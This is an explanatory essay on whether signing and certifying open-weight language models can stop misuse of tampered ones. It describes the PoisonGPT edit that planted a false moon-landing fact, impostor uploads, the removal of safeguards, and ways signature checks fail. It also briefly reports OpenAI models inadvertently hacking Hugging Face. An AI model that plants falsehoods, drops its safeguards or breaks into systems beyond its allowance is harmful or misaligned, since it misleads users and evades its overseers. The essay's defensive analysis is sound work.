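# Can certifying AI models prevent the misuse of tampered ones? What a certificate can and cannot check

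## What a tampered model is and what a certificate would claim about it

A downloadable language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine what text the model produces for a given input. Anyone who has the file can change the weights. A tampered model is one that somebody has altered after its developer finished it, without the user's knowledge or against the developer's wishes. One proposed remedy is certification, in which a named party signs a statement that a particular model has a stated property, and people who need that property use only models with such a statement.

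In July 2023, Mithril Security, a company that develops security software for AI, gave a small public demonstration of the problem called PoisonGPT. It took GPT-J-6B, a language model with about six billion weights that the research group EleutherAI had released for anyone to download, and altered one fact in it. When a user asks the altered copy who first set foot on the moon, it names Yuri Gagarin, the first human in space, instead of Neil Armstrong. *PoisonGPT*, Mithril's own account by Huynh and Hardouin, reports that the copy behaves like the original on other subjects. The only measurement it gives is a 0.1% difference in accuracy between the two models on ToxiGen, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a score) for recognising hateful statements about minority groups. This is weak evidence that nothing else changed, because ToxiGen does not test knowledge of history or spaceflight.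 It does support Mithril's narrower point that a website screening uploads by such a score would have let both models through.

Mithril then uploaded the copy to Hugging Face, the main model hub (a website where developers publish models for others to download), under the account name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real one. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that the site now has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. On the altered model's page, Mithril wrote that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. It did not disclose the planted falsehood, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Users had downloaded the model over 40 times when Hugging Face disabled the page. Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that these users almost certainly knew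 about the alteration and wanted to study it, but he was guessing.

Hugging Face disabled the deceptive page, *gpt-j-6B*, for breaching the platform's terms of service and content guidelines, according to the notice there. But Mithril directed readers to the same altered model under the company's own name, and Mithril Security's *gpt-j-6B* was still open for download in March 2026. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, reports that it later used PoisonGPT as one of the case studies behind ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

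### Two readings of the demonstration

Huynh and his co-author Jade Hardouin concluded that users cannot tell which data and algorithms produced a model, and that they need cryptographic proof of origin, which ties particular weights to a particular dataset and training program and which a user can check without trusting the publisher. In the same article they announced AICert, a product meant to provide this proof. They argued that publishing the whole training recipe would not be enough, because running it again does not in practice produce the same weights, and for a large model it costs too much to try. They considered impersonation a lesser, optional part of the attack and easy to defend against, since it relies on a user misreading the name and only EleutherAI's own administrators can upload under the real one.

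In Hugging Face's reply to Vice, its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, agreed that the origin of models and data is a key issue but called Mithril's framing an advertisement for the company. Tousignant thought the stunt showed how opaque training data is, and why developers should document that data openly and connect it verifiably to the model. Tousignant added that Hugging Face's existing procedures already limit the reach of such an event, but conceded that current methods of examining models can miss critical aspects of their behaviour.

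Neither reading fits the case very well. GPT-J's training data was not opaque, since EleutherAI states in the Hugging Face model card (the document that describes a model's purpose, training and limits) that it used the Pile, a large collection of text it had put together. Mithril edited the model after training, so even a perfect record of the training data would have held no trace of the edit. The half of Tousignant's remedy that does apply to PoisonGPT is the verifiable link between the data and a particular set of weights, which is close to what Mithril was proposing.

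Mithril's remedy goes further than this case required. A user who had confirmed that the file came from EleutherAI would have been safe from this attack without any proof about datasets. Proof of training starts to matter when the publisher itself is under suspicion. Huynh and Hardouin also imagined that case, in which an organisation or a state pushes its own model, with hidden faults, to the top of the public rankings, but the attack they staged was the easier one.

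PoisonGPT hardly tested the existing procedures. By Mithril's account, Hugging Face disabled the page because Mithril had publicly admitted that the model was malicious, and Vice reports that Mithril, though it had been in touch with Hugging Face, gave no warning of the upload. On 7 May 2026, a security firm found an imitation of an OpenAI release called Privacy Filter, with a model card copied nearly word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), it was among the most popular items on the site and had over 200,000 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed it. The repository contained a program that downloaded password-stealing or similar malware onto Windows machines, so the case doesn't show how far altered weights would spread. But it does suggest that impersonation, the part Huynh and Hardouin thought easy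 to handle, can still work on a large scale.

### Weights, hashes and signatures

PoisonGPT was possible because GPT-J is an open-weight model, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model whose weights are publicly available for download. Open source is a stricter label, which usually implies that the developer also releases the code, training data and documentation under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the model, though people disagree about exactly which parts must be included. OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* includes data from April 2025 in which over half of the commercially available general-purpose models were open-weight. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send questions over the internet. This makes it hard for a stranger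 to upload an altered copy, but customers can't inspect the weights either.

Most people who alter an open model do so for legitimate reasons. They usually fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on additional data to suit it to a task, and this changes the weights. Hugging Face lists dozens of models that other people have derived from GPT-J. Altered weights are therefore not in themselves a sign of tampering. Whether an alteration counts as tampering depends on whether the user knows about it and whether the developer objects to it. Bengio and colleagues use "tampering" differently, to mean secret interference with a system during its development. That case is harder for a certifier because there may be no clean original to compare the model with.

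A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it can be used to check whether a model matches the original. If even one bit of the file changes, the hash changes, so two people can find out whether they have the same file by comparing a few dozen characters. PoisonGPT is easy to distinguish from GPT-J this way because their weights differ, and so do their hashes. But a hash doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters. Someone who compresses a model to fit a smaller computer also changes its hash, without any malicious intent.

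A digital signature links the fingerprint to a signer's key. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from a statement. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but only a holder of the secret key can produce it. The check shows which key was used, but the user has to learn in some other way whose key it is. A thief who steals a key can sign as its owner.

Models usually come as several files. Mithril's copy of GPT-J takes up 24.2 gigabytes and consists of three large weight files and some small settings files. A publisher can list every file and its hash in a manifest and sign the manifest once. The user checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from the files on disk and compares them with those in the manifest.

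Hardware attestation is a chip's signed statement of which software and data it has loaded or run. In work on tampered models, an audit is an examination of a model's behaviour or internals for faults or hidden aims. Bengio and colleagues use the word in an older and more bureaucratic sense, to mean a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with standards, policies or procedures. A buyer who reads that a model has passed an audit should ask which kind took place, because the second could consist entirely of paperwork.

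### The parts of a certificate

Huynh and Hardouin used a school to illustrate the danger of tampered models, and a slightly fuller version of their example shows what a certificate has to contain. A school wants a chatbot to tutor its pupils in history. Nobody there can train a model, so the school turns to a supplier, who has downloaded GPT-J from a hub, fine-tuned it on lesson material and put it on a server. A supplier in 2026 would start from a newer and much stronger model, but could obtain it in the same way. The supplier offers the school a certificate. To judge what the certificate is worth, the school first has to find out what it is about, what it claims and who is making the claim.

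The subject is the model that the certificate is about. The certificate has to identify it by a hash or a signed manifest, because Mithril's altered copy was also named "GPT-J-6B". The supplier's fine-tuning produced new files with new hashes, a change that a name would have hidden. A certificate for the GPT-J that EleutherAI released therefore does not cover the tutor the pupils will use.

The claim is what the certificate asserts about that subject. Engineers at Google have developed a general scheme for systems in which one party acts on another's signed statement. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation of an open-source logging program, sets some requirements for a claim. The claimant must sign it, so that nobody can change it and the claimant can't later disown it. A reader must be able to recover the claim from the signed statement without further context. The claim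 must also be falsifiable, meaning that some possible finding would show it to be wrong. "This tutor is trustworthy" isn't falsifiable unless the claimant specifies what would count against it. A claimant could instead assert that "this tutor names Neil Armstrong when a pupil asks who first walked on the moon," which anyone with access to the tutor can test.

The claimant is whoever signs. The Google scheme also has a believer, who acts on the claim, a verifier, who can check it, and an arbiter, who deals with claimants whose claims turn out to be false. For secure websites, the claimant is a certificate authority, which vouches that a certain key belongs to a certain web domain. The believer is the user's browser, which relies on this claim when it connects. The verifier is the domain's owner, since only the owner can tell whether the authority had permission to issue the certificate. The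 arbiter is the company that makes the browser, which stops accepting an authority if it issues bad certificates.

One signed statement can bundle several claims that need different verifiers. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* uses the example of a phone maker that signs a software update. By signing, the phone maker claims that the update has a certain hash, that no other update has the same version number, and that the update works correctly and has no known weaknesses. Only the phone maker can say whether the hash belongs to a genuine release, but anybody can look for duplicate version numbers. For the last claim, the guide suggests an outside security company. The claims in the school's certificate would also need different verifiers. EleutherAI can say whether the underlying GPT-J is genuine, and only the supplier knows exactly what went into the fine-tuning.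 History teachers would need to check whether the tutor gets history right, which would take them a long time.

The school also has to decide whether to wait for any of this. Trillian describes two strategies: act on a claim at once and let others check it later, or wait until someone has verified it. The first is reasonable when the stakes are low and the claimant has a good reputation. A school that is only trying the tutor out on three teachers can act at once. The case for waiting is much stronger if the tutor is to replace a textbook.

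### Integrity, provenance and property claims

What the school can learn from a claim depends greatly on its kind. The most useful way to sort the claims comes from *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project with contributors from Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies. The paper describes three kinds, and each claim is a sentence about a model X that a party A signs.

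| Kind of claim | What A states | How it might read for the school's tutor | What remains open even if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has this hash | "These are the files we signed on 1 September" | What the model was like on 1 September |
| Provenance | Process P, with inputs I, produced model X | "We fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J-6B on these lesson texts" | Whether the process or the inputs had faults |
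| Property | Model X has property P | "The tutor scored 90% on this history test" | How the tutor answers questions that are not in the test |

Mithril could have truthfully made each kind of claim about PoisonGPT. Under the name "EleuterAI", it could have signed the manifest of the altered files, and every download would have matched. It could have stated that the model derives from EleutherAI's GPT-J-6B, which is true but leaves out the alteration. It could also have published the ToxiGen score. Any of these claims would have satisfied a school that asked only whether the model had a certificate.

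If EleutherAI had signed an integrity claim with a manifest of the genuine GPT-J, a user could have seen at once that the files in Mithril's copy did not match. This is the simplest of the claims and deals most directly with tampering, because it covers only whether anybody has changed the files since they were signed. It cannot reveal a fault that was present before signing.

Provenance claims cover more of a model's earlier history. In CoSAI's form, the claimant has to name the process and the inputs, so a complete claim about PoisonGPT would have listed the edit as a step between EleutherAI's release and Mithril's upload, and leaving it out would have made the claim false. But an outsider can't see the omission. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has changed its wording since. To judge whether the claim is true, the user depends on the claimant's honesty or on independent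 evidence of what took place, such as a hardware attestation.

Property claims come closest to what the school wants to know, and they are the hardest to prove. Signing binds a test result or another assertion to one exact model, so that a supplier can't quietly attach it to a different one. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not in itself guarantee that a model performs well or behaves fairly. The coalition also leaves misinformation and hallucination outside its remit. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, with no tampering involved.) That is a large exclusion for a history tutor. EleutherAI warns in its model card on Hugging Face that users should "Never depend upon GPT-J to produce factually accurate output", since the likeliest next word is often not the accurate one, and that the model is unfit for use with the public as it stands. A pupil could get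 a wrong date from an exact copy of GPT-J even if the school held a valid integrity claim and a truthful provenance claim for it, because neither claim covers the accuracy of the model's output.

In CoSAI's wording, all three kinds of claim end with "as attested by identity A". CoSAI expects users to decide whether they trust the claimant's identity, then check the signature, and only then believe the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, CoSAI expects them to trust that claimant less afterwards. This is a real penalty for EleutherAI or for a supplier with other schools as customers, but it would not have affected the "EleuterAI" account, which had no reputation to lose and which Mithril could have replaced the same day.

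## Deciding which kinds of misuse a certificate is meant to stop

A certificate's usefulness against an altered model depends on who altered the model and whom the alteration deceives. It could help a great deal when a school buys a history tutor and wants to be sure the model is what it appears to be. It would do little to stop someone who wants to flood social media with false history, because that person altered the model on purpose or sought out a copy that someone else had altered.

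### Six cases

The person or organisation that puts a model to use is its deployer. For the tutor, this means the school together with the supplier that runs the model for it. Most of the misuse that people hope certification will stop falls under one of six cases. (Safeguards here means the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.)

| Case | Example | Who altered the weights | Whom it deceives |
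|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped file | The supplier downloads GPT-J from a server where an intruder has replaced one of the weight files | The intruder | The supplier, and through it the school |
| Impostor release | The supplier mistakes an "EleuterAI" upload for the real EleutherAI's | The impostor | The supplier, about who published the model |
| Compromised publisher | An employee of an honest developer plants a falsehood before release, and the developer signs the files without noticing | The employee | The developer and everyone who relies on it |
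| Deceptive publisher | A company releases a history model under its own name and hides that it trained the model to play down a massacre | The publisher | Deployers and their users, about how the model behaves |
| Willing user | Someone knowingly downloads a version of a model with its safeguards removed | The user, or a stranger whose work the user wants | Nobody who handles the model, but perhaps the people who read its output |
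| Misuse of an unaltered model | A fraudster writes scam emails with the genuine GPT-J | Nobody | The people who receive the emails |

These cases can overlap. A security tester may want a model without safeguards and download one that somebody has also altered to put flaws in the code it writes. The tester wanted the missing safeguards but not the flaws, so a certificate would be as useful to the tester as to the school. The word "tampered" doesn't quite fit the deceptive publisher's model, since nobody interfered with it against its developer's wishes, but the harm to a school would be the same.

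### Who has a reason to refuse

A certificate doesn't change a model's weights, and an uncertified model runs just as well as a certified one. A certificate therefore prevents misuse only if somebody checks for it, finds it missing or wrong, and decides not to use the model. Whether it can stop a particular kind of misuse depends on whether someone in a position to refuse the model also wants to refuse it.

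When a file has been swapped, the supplier can check the certificate and wants to, because it asked for GPT-J, got something else, and could lose the school's business. The same is true of an impostor release, provided the supplier knows whose signature to look for.

If an intruder or employee has compromised an honest publisher, the supplier would still like to refuse but has no grounds, because the signature is genuine. The developer would have declined to sign if it had known. A certificate helps here only if it relies on a check that the attacker couldn't also corrupt, such as a test by an outside organisation. A deceptive publisher poses a similar problem. The school would reject the model if it knew about the massacre, but the publisher will sign whatever makes the model look good. The school needs a certificate from someone else who has examined the model and could have found the fault.

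When someone misuses an unaltered model, its certificate is valid and gives nobody grounds to refuse the model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that GPT-J powered WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals marketed on underground forums. The operators may have adapted GPT-J, but it came with no safeguards for them to remove. An integrity claim from EleutherAI would only have confirmed that they had started from the right file. Safeguards don't rule out this kind of misuse either. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence with the safeguards in place. A company that runs a closed model can ban such a customer, but the model's certificate plays no part in that decision.

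A willing user could refuse a tampered model but has no reason to. Suppose a propagandist alters GPT-J so that it credits Gagarin with the moon landing, and posts its answers from a hundred accounts. Only the propagandist handles the model, and he already knows what is wrong with it. Readers see only the posts, which don't show whether a model wrote them, or which one. A social network could demand a certificate from every account that posts AI-written text, but the propagandist could present a valid one for the genuine GPT-J and keep posting text from the altered copy.

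Certification therefore protects the public only through an honest deployer. Pupils are safer from a swapped file if their supplier checks signatures, but nobody checks them on behalf of the propagandist's readers.

But people who have a reason to check don't always do so. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security company's database had publicly flagged, for instance because loading the file could run hidden code. Open-source projects referred to 3,757 of them, about 22%. The researchers also studied 1,156 program files that used such models, and none of the recurring patterns they found included code to verify where the model came from. Some developers may have checked by hand, which wouldn't show up in their code. But these were mostly people with something to lose, and a free public warning evidently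 did not deter them all. A certificate that takes extra effort to check would probably do no better, unless the software that loads the model checks it automatically.

### How many people use openly altered models

Many people seem willing to use tampered models. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions suggest removed or weakened safeguards. The search found 8,608 repositories, about 0.4% of the models on the site. They had 43.1 million downloads in total by 9 September 2025, comparable to the 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The search terms included "roleplay", so the count may include some models that never lost any safeguards. But the label was usually accurate for the 20 models that Sokhansanj tested, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average,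 against 19.2% for a handful of unmodified models.

Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use a model. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the use of open models, warns that automated software pipelines, bots and repeated downloads inflate the counts, particularly for small models. The counts can also understate use, because a service that downloads a model once can run it for thousands of customers.

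Later counts suggest that the supply of models with safeguards removed is growing quickly. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security firm 10a Labs, lists 3,471 original models of this kind and 8,164 compressed copies of such models from January 2024 to early March 2026. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, when a tool that automates the removal of safeguards came into use, and about 338 a month after that. These figures are rough because an AI model sorted the repositories and nobody measured its error rate. WYSU counts only models altered by one popular method, and its count rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026.

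Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 models without safeguards. This includes models that never had any, so it isn't a count of altered models. The most downloaded model on their list, with about 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its developer released without safeguards. GPT-J is also on the list, with 5.9 million downloads.

It is harder to find out what people do with these models, because they mostly run on users' own machines. 10a Labs instead looked at public code on GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a model without safeguards. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve good or bad ends, and general-purpose chatbots were the largest group overall. Uploaders' descriptions of their models suggest a similar mixture. In Lin and colleagues'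 list, uploaders advertised about 30% of the models for adult role-play and under 4% for offensive cybersecurity, although users may want them for other purposes.

WYSU's examples are anecdotal and include people on X who made pornography and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched a bombing. Security researchers and police also have legitimate uses for models without safeguards, such as simulating attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool that automates the removal of safeguards, told the reporter that a few big companies should not decide what is acceptable for everyone. One can reject that argument and still accept that many people who choose to use these models mean no harm, which matters to anyone who proposes to block the models for them.

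The most recent evidence of harm comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which announced on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." (These resellers sell illicit access to models that run on a company's servers.) In Martin's account, the NCSC doesn't specify whether the attackers had altered the open models, so these attacks can't be counted as misuse of tampered ones. Either way, a missing certificate would not have deterred the attackers, because they chose their models for what they could do. The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, which suggests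 that likely victims should secure their own systems before worrying about which models attackers use.

Altered open models are good enough for some of this work. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, wrote working attacks on known web browser flaws in 12% of attempts when Anthropic tested it in September 2026. In separate tests without its safeguards, the model complied with every harmful request.

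### Deployers deceived by altered weights

There seems to be no publicly documented case in which a deployer unknowingly used altered weights and the alteration misled users. PoisonGPT doesn't qualify, since Huynh told Vice it was "rather unlikely" that anyone had used it in production. The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter doesn't either, because it spread malware, not altered weights. Nguyen and colleagues show that thousands of projects refer to models with known security flaws, but they studied how developers' code uses those models, not whether a model's answers had misled anyone.

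Some of this contrast arises because removed safeguards are easier to spot than planted falsehoods. People who remove safeguards advertise it to attract downloads, so a keyword search finds them. Someone who plants a falsehood hides it, and a school that noticed its AI tutor giving one wrong answer about the moon landing would probably take it for a hallucination. There could well be cases that nobody has recognised.

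Even so, the best data on the problem, which shows thousands of openly altered models and millions of downloads, is not a good argument for certification. It mostly measures use by people who knowingly chose an altered model, and a certificate doesn't restrain them. The case for protecting deceived deployers rests on demonstrations such as PoisonGPT, the record of impersonation and malware on model hubs, and how easy it is to compare a hash. That may well be enough to justify checking files, but it is much weaker support for an expensive scheme.

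### Refusal by hubs, hosts, employers and app stores

One reply to the willing-user argument is that intermediaries could refuse uncertified models even when users would accept them. Most people get their models through an intermediary. A hub could decline to host uncertified models, a cloud company could decline to run them, employers could block them on work computers, and app stores could reject apps that contain them.

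There is some evidence that this would have an effect. In October 2025, Sokhansanj checked the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large service that lets programmers use models on other companies' servers, and found only one without safeguards. So most people who want such a model have to download it and run it themselves, which puts some of them off. Convenience seems to matter a good deal. 10a Labs found that the number of applications began to climb in mid-2025, months before the jump in new models. The rise coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that lets people fetch and run a model with a single command. One family of models without safeguards powers 30% of the applications, mainly because it is in Ollama's library by default. The supply is also concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. If the main hub and Ollama both refused to host these models, many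 casual users would probably give up.

But the intermediaries don't have a consistent reason to refuse. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October 2026 the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks, yet Stokel-Walker found similar models still on the site a month later, some from the same uploader. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why. When Nvidia agreed to buy the company in September, Huang promised that it would keep supporting open models "from every model builder". A hub attracts users by having nearly everything, so each refusal makes it less attractive than its rivals, unless the law requires all hubs to refuse alike. Some hosts profit from the demand for models without safeguards. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai, a company that sells access to 144 models,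 commissioned such a version of a Mistral model. Other people then made 73 compressed copies of it.

It is also unclear how much certificates would help a hub decide which models to host. As long as uploaders put "uncensored" in the name, a hub that wants to exclude such models can search for the word. Uploaders would presumably respond by choosing blander names, and the hub would then have to test models or refuse any without a certificate. Refusing uncertified models would turn away a great many harmless ones to catch a small number of harmful ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that about a third had no model card, let alone a signed statement.

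Employers have a better reason to refuse, since a tampered model could end up in their own products. But an employer that refuses for this reason is acting as a deployer protecting itself, and its rules don't apply to a laptop at home. App stores can keep some applications off phones, but Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running models without safeguards, which people can open without going through a store. At least 110 of the projects that 10a Labs found connect to the messaging service Telegram, where a user only has to start a chat.

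The greatest difficulty for all these intermediaries is that weights can be copied. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models on their list had spread from Hugging Face to five other platforms. One account that had made 936 compressed copies later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs says that copies remain elsewhere but gives no count. Weidmann told WYSU that he was working to keep his tool available in case the hubs start removing such models.

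Once someone has a model's file, they can use it without an intermediary. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WYSU that people can now remove a model's safeguards at home with a laptop costing about 400 dollars. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a scan of the public internet that found 175,000 computers in 130 countries running open models outside the controls of any platform. Most of them ran the same few models, and nothing suggests that their owners are mainly criminals, but nobody can demand a certificate from them. The scan also could not have found machines that only their owners can reach. Even if every hub refused uncertified models, the copies that people have already downloaded would keep working.

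## Checking that a file is the one its publisher released

A deployer can start guarding against altered models by checking that its copy matches the one the publisher released. For GPT-J this takes a minute or two on an ordinary computer, and it would have exposed PoisonGPT. The mathematics behind the check is very strong, and most of the ways it can fail involve people and procedures. GPT-J was released years before a common standard for signing models existed, so this example assumes that EleutherAI signed the release as a publisher could today.

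### Signing and verifying a release

CoSAI recommends a format called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of openly shared software, developed it with engineers from Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer. The first stable version of the software came out in April 2025, nearly two years after PoisonGPT, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. With OMS, EleutherAI and the school's supplier would do the following:

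1. EleutherAI computes the SHA-256 hash of every file in the release. (SHA-256 is the most widely used method of hashing.) This includes the settings files as well as the weights.
2. It lists the file names and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with its secret key.
4. It uploads the model together with a small separate file that contains the manifest and the signature.
5. The supplier downloads everything, from Hugging Face or anywhere else.
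6. The supplier checks that the signer is EleutherAI and that the signature fits the manifest.
7. It recomputes the hash of each file on its own disk and compares the results with the manifest. If even one differs, the release fails.
8. If they all match, it loads the model.

The supplier checks the signer before the hashes because matching hashes are worthless if the wrong person wrote the manifest. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that keeping the signature in its own file lets people sign and verify a model without repackaging it. CoSAI notes that when a hub offers the same model in several file formats, a user who needs one format can check only that format's files against the manifest. It adds that a publisher can split a very large file and hash each portion separately.

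### What an attacker would have to do

SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash, so there are 2^256 possible hashes. According to *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a hash function is secure only if it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash, which is called a collision, and hard to find an input that produces a given hash.

A collision is the easier of the two to find, because the attacker doesn't have to match a particular hash. With n files there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching, so a match becomes likely once n is around 2^128, or roughly 3.4 × 10^38 files. A machine that computed a billion billion hashes per second would need about 11 trillion years to hash that many.

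Even a collision would not help an outsider replace one of EleutherAI's signed files, because the outsider has to match the hash of a file that already exists, which takes vastly more attempts. A collision could help a dishonest insider, who might prepare two versions of GPT-J with the same hash, have EleutherAI sign the good one, and later swap in the other.

The check also works only if nobody can forge EleutherAI's signature. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement reporting mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It names no algorithms, so it does not show that anyone can forge the signatures on models. But it does give publishers a reason to move to the newer US post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, and to make sure they can change algorithms again later. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move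 to quantum-resistant encryption*, considers the ability to change algorithms to be the best measure of readiness.

The table below shows what happens to four possible downloads. In the middle column, the supplier correctly expects EleutherAI's signature. In the last column, it has mistakenly accepted "EleuterAI", the name of the impostor account.

| What the supplier downloads | Expecting EleutherAI | Expecting "EleuterAI" |
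|---|---|---|
| The genuine files with EleutherAI's signature | Passes | Fails, wrong signer |
| Altered weights with EleutherAI's manifest and signature | Fails, a hash differs | Fails, wrong signer |
| Altered weights and a rewritten manifest, with EleutherAI's old signature | Fails, the signature doesn't fit the manifest | Fails, wrong signer |
| Altered weights and a new manifest, signed by "EleuterAI" | Fails, wrong signer | Passes |

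The final row shows what Mithril could have uploaded. Whether the supplier caught the problem would have depended entirely on which name it expected.

### Signing without a long-lived key

A publisher can sign with an ordinary key that it keeps for years, but it must then protect the key and replace it if it leaks. Google argues that the average developer doesn't want to do this and recommends Sigstore, a set of tools and services that lets people sign with an account they already have. OMS supports both methods.

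Suppose an engineer at EleutherAI signs GPT-J through Sigstore. She logs in with an identity provider, a company that already manages her account, such as Google or GitHub. The provider issues a token, a short signed message confirming which account has logged in. Her computer generates a new pair of keys and sends the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate linking the public key to her account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, this certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. She signs the manifest with the secret key and then no longer needs it, so she doesn't have to store a key that someone could steal. An automated training program can follow the same steps under its own identity.

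Sigstore then records the signature and the certificate in a transparency log, a public list of signing events. EleutherAI publishes proof of this entry with the model. The entry shows that the signing happened while the certificate was still valid, so the supplier can verify the signature years later.

The log can also help expose a rogue employee who signs a model without approval, but it can't prevent the signing, and the supplier's check would still pass. Sigstore therefore goes a bit too far when it writes that the log helps with monitoring so that a rogue employee can't release a model as if the company had signed it. The log leaves a public record, which helps if somebody at EleutherAI watches it and notices a signature that the organisation never approved. Because the log contains hashes, not weights, an outsider would see that someone had signed a model but not what was wrong with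 it.

Google makes a similar claim about targeted attacks, saying that every user gets exactly the same model because the log is public. A publisher could still sign a special version of GPT-J for one school, but it would have to leave a second entry in the log, which would risk exposing the version.

### What the supplier gains

The main benefit is that the supplier no longer has to trust whoever stores or delivers the files. CoSAI says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model. That is a fair claim, but only if the supplier verifies the signature and learned EleutherAI's identity from somewhere other than the hub. A dishonest hub could still refuse to deliver GPT-J, or deliver an older signed version, but it could not change the weights unnoticed. The same is true of a mirror (a site that hosts copies of another site's files), a colleague's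 hard drive or an intruder on the network. Hubs do get broken into. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face in July. A break-in may not reach the model files, but signatures would let users check that themselves instead of relying on the hub.

EleutherAI would also benefit from signing everything it released, because it could then show that the model crediting Gagarin with the moon landing was not its own. If a bad file got through, the supplier could search its servers for that file's hash and find every copy, whatever its name.

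### How the check fails

The simplest way for a signature check to fail is for the signature to be missing. An attacker who can't forge EleutherAI's signature can delete it, and a supplier that accepts unsigned models will load the altered copy without warning. A missing signature is suspicious only if the supplier knows that the publisher always signs, in which case it can reasonably refuse the file. Most publishers rarely sign their models, so a supplier that refused unsigned files would have to reject nearly everything from them.

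Accepting the wrong identity is more dangerous, because the software then reports success. To verify a Sigstore signature, the user enters the identity they expect and the provider that vouches for it. A supplier that copied the expected identity from Mithril's upload page would have entered "EleuterAI" and passed the altered model. The supplier needs to get the identity from a separate source, such as EleutherAI's website. CoSAI recommends that organisations keep a deployment policy that lists the signers they accept. This defends well against lookalike names, because a person has to read each name carefully only once and the software compares every letter from then on. Without such a list, a valid signature could help an impostor by making the page look more official.

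Ordinary keys have a similar weak point. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to download the company's public certificate from the same web service that supplies the model. An intruder who controlled that service could try to replace both, and a user with no earlier copy of the certificate might not notice. The verification program could also be a fake that approves any file. Nvidia advises users to check the program's hash when they install it, because attackers publish imitations of popular programs too.

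If someone steals the publisher's key and signs a tampered file with it, the supplier sees nothing wrong, because the hashes match, the signature is valid and the name is correct. CoSAI cites the attack on SolarWinds, a software company, as a case in which attackers got malicious files signed. The publisher has to discover the theft, announce it and tell users to stop accepting the key. A supplier that never checks for such announcements will keep trusting the key.

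Sigstore removes the long-lived key, but signing still depends on the engineer's account. A thief who takes over her login can obtain a new certificate and sign a model as her. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of hijacking among its threat scenarios and notes that people trust a compromised account more if it has a good reputation, a verified badge or many downloads. Sigstore's advantage is that the theft leaves a timestamped entry in its log, while signing with a stolen ordinary key leaves no such record.

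An insider who alters the weights before the publisher signs them doesn't need the signing key. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's internal models. Google says its guarantee assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. CoSAI advises publishers to sign at the end of training and again at publication. If an employee changes the model between the two signings, the hashes will differ, but they won't reveal tampering during training.

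A verifier that checks only the files listed in the manifest can miss a file that an intruder has added. If the intruder leaves all of EleutherAI's files unchanged and adds one containing a program, every listed hash will still match. The software that loads the model may pick up certain extra files automatically because of their names, so the program could run. Verifiers can prevent this by rejecting any download that contains unlisted files, and CoSAI suggests that hubs do the same. Publishers also have to list the settings files, since these affect how the model reads text and an attacker may find them easier to edit than the weights.

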